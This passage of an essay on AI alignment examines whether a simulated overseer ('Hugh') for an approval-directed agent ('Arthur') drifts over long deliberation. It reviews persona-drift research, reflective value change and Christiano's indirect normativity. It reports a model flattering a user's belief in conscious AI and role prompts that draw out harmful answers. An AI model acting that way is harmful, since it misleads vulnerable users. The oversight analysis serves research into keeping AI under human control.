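If the simulated Hugh has a 0.1% chance of departing from the real one at each step, the chance of no departure in $t$ steps is $0.999^t$. This is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000. A three-hour deliberation would almost certainly contain a departure.

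A departure may not matter, though. Real people have stray thoughts all the time and most of them lead nowhere. Let $x(t)$ be the difference between the simulated Hugh's concern for the tenant and the real Hugh's after $t$ steps, and suppose that

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is random with a standard deviation of 0.01. If $a$ is below 1, a little of the deviation fades at each step. If $a$ is exactly 1, past deviations stay and new ones add to them. Above 1, the deviation feeds on itself. Starting from zero, the typical size of the deviation is:

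| Steps | $a = 0.99$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 4,900 |

If concern runs from 0 to 1, a deviation of 0.07 is minor and 1.0 is the largest possible. The figure of 4,900 reflects exponential growth, which would hit some limit long before reaching that value.

After 100 steps, the three minds look much the same, so a test of that length could not show whether a simulated Hugh would stay close to the real one for three hours or become a different person.

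A self-correcting mind can also settle in the wrong place. If every step adds a small constant push $b$ as well as the noise, and $a$ is below 1, the average deviation settles at $b/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.99$ and a push of 0.005, it settles at 0.5, and checking only whether the simulation is stable would not reveal the error.

People have habits that correct their thinking. Hugh might stop to make tea, remember the tenant's face and feel ashamed of himself. Other habits distort their thinking, such as going over a grievance until it seems enormous. A faithful simulation needs both kinds in the right proportions, and quick ratings contain little evidence about either.

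In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how language models' deviations change from turn to turn. In one task, models kept rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while a user asked for a chattier style. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The researchers measured how far each model's word predictions were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. The gap fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing.

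They then compared the size of the gap on each turn with its change by the next. In the writing task without reminders, the results correspond to values of $a$ between about −0.4 and 0.04. This is good evidence against runaway drift over eight turns. It is weaker evidence that the models corrected themselves, because a gap that varied randomly around a fixed level, independently of the previous turn, would also give a value near zero. A constant push could have produced that fixed level.

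### Drift in assistant characters

Much of the research on drift is about chatbots playing their usual Assistant character. These studies show how firmly training holds a model to a character. They can't show how far a simulation would move from a real person, because there is no person whose considered judgement defines what the Assistant should think.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played up to 275 roles, from editor to ghost. The difference between the activity of the default Assistant and the average activity across roles defines a direction, and a model's position along it indicates how much the model is currently acting like the Assistant.

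They followed this position through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. When one user mentioned that relatives were worried about the user's growing belief in a conscious AI, Qwen 3 32B replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

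The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. The models' positions therefore seem to have depended more on what the user had just said than on where they already were. In another conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker who dealt in inside information, but several ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to acting like the Assistant. The next step was a request for help with a fake passport, and when the researchers repeated that step several times, Qwen refused in half of the attempts.

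This is less reassuring for a simulated Hugh who thinks alone, because the latest message is always his own last thought, and there is no user to change the subject if that thought is harsh.

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, using 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They copied each session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say in a fresh conversation that it has no preferences, but simply name Python after a long session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the usual Assistant style. They compared these scores with the same model's scores after meaningless text of the same length.

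Twenty-three models received the same 9,643-step session, and 17 of them scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the meaningless text. Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, then shrank slightly instead of building up. It also persisted through compaction, in which the system replaces a long history with a summary. The average change over 169 compactions was 0.03 points.

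The effect looks more like a constant push than an accumulation of errors. Text from unrelated sessions and the same session in shuffled order had similar effects, so the cause was probably the kind of text, not a chain of thoughts. The size of the effect is also uncertain. One judge found an average drop of 0.165 points across the sessions, but five judges disagreed about whether scores fell or rose on average. Newer models differ widely, with a drop of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

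The 23 models were also reading a session that Claude had produced, so for most of them the experiment did not test what happens when a model builds on its own output. Conversations between copies of one model come closer to testing this. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, sometimes with a copy of the same model and sometimes with a different one.

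When copies of a model debated each other, the conversations started out alike but moved towards an end state characteristic of that model. Researchers call this an attractor. Claude Haiku, for instance, increasingly commented on the conversation itself. The end states were distinct. The average squared distance from one model's final replies to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread among its own final replies. The pattern also appeared when neither copy had a side to argue.

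Different models pulled each other's final replies about 24% closer together on average. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end states, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%.

Ko and Geiping also describe a 2025 Anthropic finding that at least 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerated the other's warmth, which would mean $a$ was above 1 until the conversation reached its end state. The debates showed no such general tendency. When the models had no side to argue, they settled at moderate levels of support for the topic and did not become steadily more extreme.

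A long simulated deliberation could settle into the habits of the model that runs it. Christiano imagined that Hugh would have assistants to help him think. If one model played both Hugh and his assistants, they would all share its habits, so none would be likely to notice the drift.

### Drift in simulated people

Studies of simulated people suggest that a simulation can be wrong long before errors build up. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave language models about 1,200 personas based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had assigned values on two scales, one running from traditional to secular. Each persona took part in about six conversations on subjects such as the retirement age and kept summaries of what had happened. Another model judged which values the personas expressed.

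| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Drifted later | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Expressed their assigned values, without demographic details | 71.0% | 68.3% | 39.0% |

These figures use the stricter of two measures. Most personas failed at the start and few moved afterwards, so the simulated population was fairly stable but inaccurate. Many personas that should have had moderate views ended up traditional and focused on economic and physical security.

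The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Atif and colleagues would count any drift during a persona's first two conversations, which averaged nearly ten turns each, as a failure at the start. They also compared those two conversations with the persona's whole history, which includes them, so they may have understated the later drift.

The last row of the table comes from a smaller test with 82 personas. All three models expressed the assigned values more often when the personas lacked details such as age, religion and occupation. The details may have made the models rely on stereotypes, so Arthur's builders have reason to check whether each fact they add about Hugh improves the simulation. The personas were also much less likely to express their assigned values when instructed to be persuasive. A simulated Hugh trying to win an argument with himself might lose track of his values in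 the same way.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* found much larger changes within a single conversation. For 28 turns, four recent models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. Four judge models repeatedly rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. When nobody intervened, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

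There were no real students for comparison, and a real student might also seem less distracted later in a conversation. But that probably doesn't fully explain a fall of more than 70%. One theory is that the original description of the student influences the model less as the conversation grows.

The two studies may differ partly because they measured different things. Broad values come up whenever a persona discusses the retirement age, while habits such as losing the thread of a story can fade without anyone noticing. Hugh's wish for Arthur to ask him first may be more like these habits. If nothing in the deliberation brings the wish up, the simulation could lose it without ever producing a thought that is obviously unlike him.

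Training on a person's own words may help a simulation of that person stay in character for longer. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, simulated real speakers from an appeals court, a school board and a district council. They compared models given only a description of each speaker and some sample remarks with models also trained on transcripts of the meetings. A classifier then labelled each simulated remark by whether it could have come from the real speaker. Depending on the model, the share that passed was 26% to 38% without the training and 51% to 58% with it.

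The researchers measured drift by checking how often another classifier could identify the intended speaker in the first and last tenths of each simulated meeting.

| Change in identification rate, in percentage points | GPT-OSS-120B | LLaMA-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and examples only | −18 | −4 | −10 |
| Also trained on transcripts | −5 | −9 | +10 |

Training reduced the decline in GPT-OSS, increased it in LLaMA and turned it into a gain in Qwen. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the later parts of a meeting may suit the trained models better because the remarks used in training had plenty of conversation before them. Each model's input included only the most recent 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so an early mistake could influence the end of the meeting only if later speakers kept repeating it.

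These classifiers measure how people talk, which may have little to do with what they want. The researchers also checked whether speakers voted in line with what they had argued. In versions that labelled each remark with its purpose, such as proposing a motion, measured agreement was lower after training in all three models, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish a real decline. In GPT-OSS, for example, it went from 89% to 70%.

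### Bringing a simulation back

The study of the simulated student compared three ways to slow the drift. In the first two, the models received either a short reminder to stay in character or the full description again, at fixed times. In the third, they received new instructions about the behaviours that had faded, but only when the rating had moved too far.

| | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
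|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description again | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instructions about faded behaviours | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Giving the reminder or the description only after signs of drift appeared worked no better overall than giving it on a fixed schedule. Information about what to correct helped much more than information about when to correct it.

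The specific instructions came from a model that compared the student's current behaviour with the same student's behaviour at the first rating. This method keeps a simulation close to its starting point. If the simulated Hugh cared too little about the tenant from the beginning, it would preserve that error. A better target would be the real Hugh's judgements in similar cases, where he has supplied any.

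Reminders had smaller effects in Dongre and colleagues' work. Reminding the simulated customers of the goal twice reduced their gap from the reference model by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the customers' behaviour by 16% to 27%. In the writing task, reminders lowered the estimated long-run gap for a small LLaMA model but raised it slightly for a larger one.

Ding and colleagues returned most of their coding models to the usual Assistant style with a single exchange of about 78 tokens. The exchange included a statement that the model was an AI without preferences and an example of a short, plain answer. But on a test of following strict formatting instructions, an exchange that did not mention the model's identity helped just as much. The first exchange may therefore have made the models more obedient in general instead of correcting what had changed.

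A more direct method acts on the model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position along the Assistant direction. They intervened only when the model's activity fell below it, adding just enough of that direction to bring the activity back up to the minimum. This cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to draw them out, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

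Builders could look for a similar direction for Hugh, but position along one direction is a crude measure of character. In the same study, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A limit that kept the simulation generally like Hugh could still let its concern for the tenant fade.

Another option is to keep each stretch of thinking short. If something reset the deviation to zero every 100 steps, its typical size would never exceed about 0.11, even with $a = 1.001$. Running many separate deliberations and averaging their ratings would also reduce random errors. With $a = 1$, averaging 100 independent runs would reduce the typical deviation after 10,000 steps from 1.0 to 0.1. Averaging would not reduce the effect of a constant push, which would affect every run in the same way.

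Only the real Hugh can reliably reset the simulation, and at one thought a second he would have to check it 108 times in three hours. That is about as much work as thinking the question through himself. He might also reject a conclusion from the second hour as a mistake when he would have come to believe it if he had thought for two hours himself.

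## How long reflection could change even a faithful copy

A reflective change is a change of values that the real overseer would also undergo after the same deliberation. Making the simulation more accurate would reduce accumulated error but would not prevent reflective change. After thinking for a thousand years, even a perfect copy of Hugh might therefore have aims that Hugh would not recognise.

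### Christiano's 2012 formalisation

Christiano had proposed something similar before he wrote about Arthur. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying what is good by describing how someone could find out. Christiano turned this idea into an exact definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). His later explanation in *What is paul-boxing?* separates it into two parts.

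One part builds a model of a person. Put someone in a box, record everything that goes in and everything the person does in response, and find the simplest model that fits the record. If the inputs are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the outputs are $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and $|M|$ is the length of a program $M$, the model is

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \bigl\{\, |M| : M(x_1,\dots,x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i \,\bigr\}.$$

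The other part places this model in an imagined environment with a very powerful computer and unlimited time. Whatever the simulated person finally concludes defines what is valuable. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the same idea by defining the utility of a possible world as how good Christiano would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. An AI would then choose the action with the highest expected utility.

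The AI only has to estimate how the thousand years of thought would end, without anyone running them, and some estimates are easy. For example, it could be confident that Hugh would still want strangers kept out of the donors' bank accounts. The definition also lets people who are worried about a catastrophe leave the hard philosophy to an imagined person with no deadline.

To Christiano's knowledge, this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if something pursued it without restriction, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He later gave two reasons for moving away from it. An AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract calculation, and the people inside the calculation would live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions.

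### A few hours at a desk

By 2014, Christiano also worried that thinking for a very long time, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, might change his priorities. He wrote in *Approval directed agents* that he might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

A perfect copy of Hugh who reached that second conclusion would be right, and he could lose interest in the donors without making any mistake in his reasoning.

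Self-interest causes similar trouble. If Hugh cares partly about his own comfort, his copy cares partly about the copy's comfort. Dai raised this concern, and Christiano accepted that it could affect idealised versions of people. The problem would be worst over long periods, when the copy has his own life to look after.

Christiano suggested shortening the reflection and predicting what Hugh would say after "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". A few hours are easier to predict than a century. Hugh's values and beliefs should not change much in a few hours of ordinary life, and he would have little time to follow lines of thought that nobody foresaw.

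The remedy is stronger than it may seem, because each rating starts again from the same Hugh. A billion ratings at three hours each would total about 340,000 years of thought, but no copy of Hugh would experience more than three hours of it.

It also removes part of the imagined Hugh's advantage over the real one, because Arthur can't have a Hugh who has thought for centuries but is still much the same as he was when he started.

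### Letting real people do the thinking

Christiano later preferred that real people do the long thinking. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, he discusses research on getting an AI to report what it knows. He hopes that AI will keep people's options open while giving them the time, space and safety to work out what they want. He adds that every proposal he has seen for replacing this process with AI seemed really bad to him.

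He has also sketched how an AI could measure whether it was protecting the process. Every hour, people consider who they have just become and estimate what fraction of their value the change has lost. Call this $\ell_t$. Much later, when they understand far more than the AI did, they give its whole record a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The AI tries to maximise

$$U = s \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \ell_t).$$

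Losing 0.001% of the value an hour for 10,000 hours leaves about 90% of it, while losing 0.1% an hour leaves about 0.005%. If something kills the person and replaces them with an obedient robot, the loss for that hour is 100% and $U$ is zero, however highly the robot rates everything afterwards. The formula multiplies the scores because an AI that added them could make up for one terrible hour with many good ones. Christiano thought the formula had many problems but that something like it would probably work.

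Real people have no special reason to suspect that they exist only to settle a question about values, so one of the worries from 2014 mostly goes away. But real people share a world with the AI, which can influence them while it protects them. One commenter pointed out that a hypothetical deliberation can be sealed off from the AI's influence, so an AI that starts out badly mistaken could still correct itself once it computed the hypothetical people's conclusions more accurately. If the AI has already damaged real people, their conclusions may be damaged too.

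Christiano answered that someone can detect tampering without first settling what the person really wants. That requires a checker who understands everything relevant that the AI understands, which he considers the core of the safety problem.

Real deliberation is also far too slow for most of Arthur's decisions. When the stranger logs in at two in the morning, Arthur can't wait for Hugh to wake up, so he needs a prediction of what Hugh would say. Waiting for the real Hugh makes sense for large questions that aren't urgent, such as what the charity should become over the next fifty years.

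### Learning and corruption

Suppose a perfect copy of Hugh thinks about the elderly tenant for a year. At the start he would never evict her, but by the end he favours it. The real Hugh would have changed his mind in the same way. The copy may have learned something during that year, or his judgement may have got worse.

Some changes are easy to classify because they come from learning a fact. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, then stops caring about its happiness when he finds out that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. Hugh likewise learns a fact when he discovers that the lockout lasts one night, not a week.

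Other changes are not based on such a fact. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He could see the book as a kind of brainwashing or as showing him a better way to live, and after reading it he would certainly say the latter. Three tests might distinguish learning from corruption in cases like this.

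#### The earlier self's consent

Hugh could ask whether he would have endorsed the change beforehand. The altruist would not have agreed to become an egoist, so on this test he should leave the novel alone. The test also fits Christiano's picture of how approval-directed agents improve. He expects overseers to want to be replaced by wiser overseers who share their values.

The main objection to letting Hugh veto any change he can't yet understand is that people know less before a change than after it. A seven-year-old might well refuse puberty, and that would be a poor reason to prevent it. The comparison is imperfect, because adults can tell children how puberty turned out, while nobody can tell Hugh what a thousand years of thought is like. Even so, the veto will also block some of what he most needs to learn.

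Asking for Hugh's consent at each step doesn't solve this. If his concern for the tenant starts at 0.90 and he would accept any single argument that lowers it by 0.01, eighty such arguments would bring it down to 0.10. The original Hugh would be appalled by the result, even though each version of him endorsed the next.

Asking the later Hugh whether he approves would be worse. Someone who has been turned into a fanatic usually thinks the process helped him see the truth, and Carlsmith concludes that almost any set of values could pass this test.

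#### The order of the arguments

Hugh's conclusions should not depend on the order in which he reads the arguments. If he would reach the same conclusion in any order, that seems to count in its favour.

The argument from numbers is that the charity should sell the tenant's house, because the sale would feed 300 families, each of whom matters as much as she does. The argument from trust is that the charity should not sell, because she has built her life around staying there and a charity must not treat a person who depends on it as an asset to be traded for something better.

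Hugh is convinced by whichever argument he hears first. If he hears the argument from numbers first, the argument from trust sounds like special pleading for the one person whose face he knows. If he hears the argument from trust first, the figure of 300 families sounds like an excuse for doing what he has just agreed is wrong.

Let $x$ be Hugh's opinion, from −1 for keeping the tenant to 1 for selling, and suppose that an argument moves him further when he already leans its way:

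$$\text{numbers: } x \to x + 0.5(1 + x), \qquad \text{trust: } x \to x - 0.5(1 - x).$$

| Order | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, then trust | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trust, then numbers | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The same man ends up on opposite sides depending on the order in which he hears the same two arguments. Thinking for longer widens the gap. If he goes through the arguments again in the same order, his opinion moves to 0.81 or −0.81, and a third round takes it to the end of the scale. If each argument always moved him by exactly 0.5, both orders would leave him at zero, so the split arises only because accepting one argument changes how much the next one moves him.

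Builders could test whether the order of arguments changes a simulated Hugh's conclusions, a test nobody can run on a real person. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and Arthur could try a sample of a thousand. Even where the results differ, they may rule out some conclusions. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that many of his own idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks.

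Agreement between the orders would not prove that Hugh had learned anything. Someone who tries heroin and opera may end up craving heroin whichever came first. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea that would capture every version of a person on the way to full information but still be in some sense wrong. Disagreement would not prove corruption either. People fall in love with different partners, towns and professions depending on which they meet first, usually without being corrupted by it.

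#### Change through reasons

The cause of the change may be what matters. If Hugh turned against the tenant because he was exhausted, or because a drug had dulled his sympathy, he wasn't responding to a reason for evicting her. Carlsmith discusses making this more exact by asking whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. For example, an orator who could convince Hugh of anything isn't giving him evidence for any particular claim.

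But ordinary attachments fail this test too. Hugh loves the town where he grew up, but he would have loved another town if his parents had moved. The egoist novel might pass, because its effect depends on its content.

The deeper objection is that what Hugh counts as a reason depends partly on his values. The tenant's frightened face is a distraction to someone who has accepted the argument from numbers, but it may be the most important evidence there is to someone who has accepted the argument from trust. Hugh might also learn more about what he owes her by having tea in her kitchen than from any argument, and a rule that admitted only arguments would exclude what he learned there.

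The discovery about the lockout passes all three tests. The year of thought about the tenant gives a mixed result, since Hugh might have consented at every step and responded only to reasons, yet still have reached a different conclusion if he had started with a different argument. The tests provide no way to decide which result should count for more. They are more useful for finding changes that Arthur shouldn't rely on than for certifying the rest.

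### Who chooses the ideal conditions

Under the 2012 definition, whatever the imagined person concludes is the correct answer, so we can't judge their method of inquiry by whether it finds the truth, as we can in science. Many philosophers hold a similar view about value itself, which Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for you if, and because, you would care about it after some process that improved you as a judge. Carlsmith is drawn to the view but can't find a process with a special claim to be the right one.

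Full information is the most natural candidate. A person who knew everything would need a brain far larger than a human one, and Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns aren't conscious, and the being can't explain their appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. The human Carlsmith would choose a world of happy puppies, which the being calls a ridiculous mistake. It isn't clear that there is any fact about which of them is right.

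He could let his present self choose the process, but his present self is also undecided about that and might choose badly. If an improved self is to choose instead, someone must first say what counts as an improvement. And if ten copies thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for a million years would seem better, with no obvious place to stop.

Other philosophers had raised related doubts about full-information accounts, which say that a person's good is what they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant. J. David Velleman argued that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are represented. Hugh could picture the tenant's situation as a row of figures or as a film of her packing, and complete information doesn't determine which. David Sobel questioned whether one mind could know firsthand what many different lives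 are like, because having lived some of them changes how others would feel. Connie Rosati asked why someone so changed by all this knowledge should have authority over the person they were before.

If these critics are right, a perfect simulation can't remove the problem, because the people who set up the deliberation partly decide its outcome when they choose how long Hugh thinks, what he reads and how he pictures it. Carlsmith responds by treating such imagined selves as advisers whom he can listen to or ignore. The real Hugh can do the same, but Arthur can't, because he has to act on the result.

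The critics' case is weaker when Hugh reflects for only a few hours at a desk. The length of time is still arbitrary, since four hours would do as well as three. But Hugh is recognisably the same person afterwards, so it is much less puzzling why his opinion should count.

### A familiar and supportive setting

Dai has suggested improving the surroundings in which a person reflects instead of shortening the reflection. An emulation of the person, a working copy of the whole brain, would live in a virtual environment that is familiar, safe and supportive, with other people for company. Nothing there would be strange enough to push the person's judgement outside its normal range, and no powerful outsider could get in to manipulate anyone. An AI could aim at whatever a group of such people would settle on after reflection.

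The full computation would be far too large to run, so Dai proposed giving the AI a hint that it can make progress by learning from real people for now. If those people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised group would say.

One commenter would have trusted people living through a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it in comfort. Christiano replied that idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their views, and the commenter largely accepted this. But some experiences are too unpleasant for that to work well, since hardly anyone would volunteer for torture, even if a decision depended on knowing what it is like.

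A more serious objection is that human deliberation may be safe only because of the limits people ordinarily face. Someone might want to make himself 100% certain that God exists before thinking further. He can't edit his own mind, so he goes on thinking, and eventually realises that the plan was bad. In another case, a person who had just heard of a new theory of decision-making resolved to follow it for ever, and was later glad there had been no way to make the commitment binding.

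Hugh's life is full of such limits. He gets tired, he forgets, and his sister tells him when he is being pompous. He drops most of his worst ideas within days. A thousand years with a powerful computer would remove many of these checks, and a comfortable virtual village might remove others. The designers could restore some by making him sleep and forbidding him to alter his own brain. But they would first need to know which limits matter, and nobody has a complete list.

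The people inside could look for the dangers themselves and test risky ideas on a few isolated volunteers. But they might notice a danger only after it had changed them. A critic of indirect normativity added that different people think of different dangers, so the village would need a large and varied population. A large population would have politics, which could also make a long deliberation go wrong.

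### What short deliberation gives up

The case for keeping deliberations short is therefore strong, but Arthur's decisions can only be as good as Hugh's ability to judge them. Suppose a plan takes 40 hours of study to assess properly, and Hugh has only three hours.

| Plan | Rating after three hours | Rating after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Excellent but hard to follow | 0.50 | 0.95 |
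| Attractive, with a hidden flaw | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With three hours, Arthur picks the plan with the hidden flaw, and with 40 he picks the excellent one. If Hugh protects himself by giving a low rating to anything he can't check in time, Arthur falls back on the familiar plan. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano says that if Arthur turns out to be cleverer than Hugh expected, the only problem is that some of the cleverness is wasted. That is true if Hugh is strict about plans he doesn't understand, but if he rates them generously, he can approve a disastrous one.

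Another approach is to add more thinkers without making any of them think longer. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person who can question a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to another such machine, and so on. If Hugh and his copies each ask ten questions, down to four levels below him, 11,111 Hughs work on the problem. At an hour each, that is more than five years of full-time work, but nobody thinks for more than an hour.

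The page calls this a problematic model of a human's enlightened judgement, but the best precise one available at the time. It also says that a more guarded Hugh, who refuses questions and arguments that might lead him astray, makes the system more likely to serve his interests but less able to solve hard problems.

Dai pointed out another drawback of schemes like this. When people follow an argument or learn a subject, their minds change in ways they can't fully write down. If each Hugh stops after an hour and passes on only his notes, whatever he couldn't put into words is lost. That would include a growing obsession, but also the judgement that people acquire by working on a problem for months. Fourteen Hughs with three hours each could check the 40-hour plan if its parts could be understood separately, but they might never understand it if each part made sense only to someone who had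 absorbed the earlier ones.

In Christiano's essay, Hugh can also increase the overseer's powers gradually. A Hugh who has thought for three hours could approve of consulting one who has thought for six, who could approve of consulting one who has thought for twelve. After 22 doublings, the Hugh being consulted would have thought for more than a thousand years. Each decision would look modest, as the 80 small arguments about the tenant did. It would be safer for the three-hour Hugh to review the final proposal himself, but he might not understand it.

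Arthur can sometimes put the question off until the real Hugh has thought about it for as long as he likes. He can leave the tenant where she is for another year, because the charity can sell the house later but could not easily undo an eviction. But the company that wants the families' letters may withdraw its offer on Friday, so Hugh would have to judge it with whatever he could learn by Thursday night.
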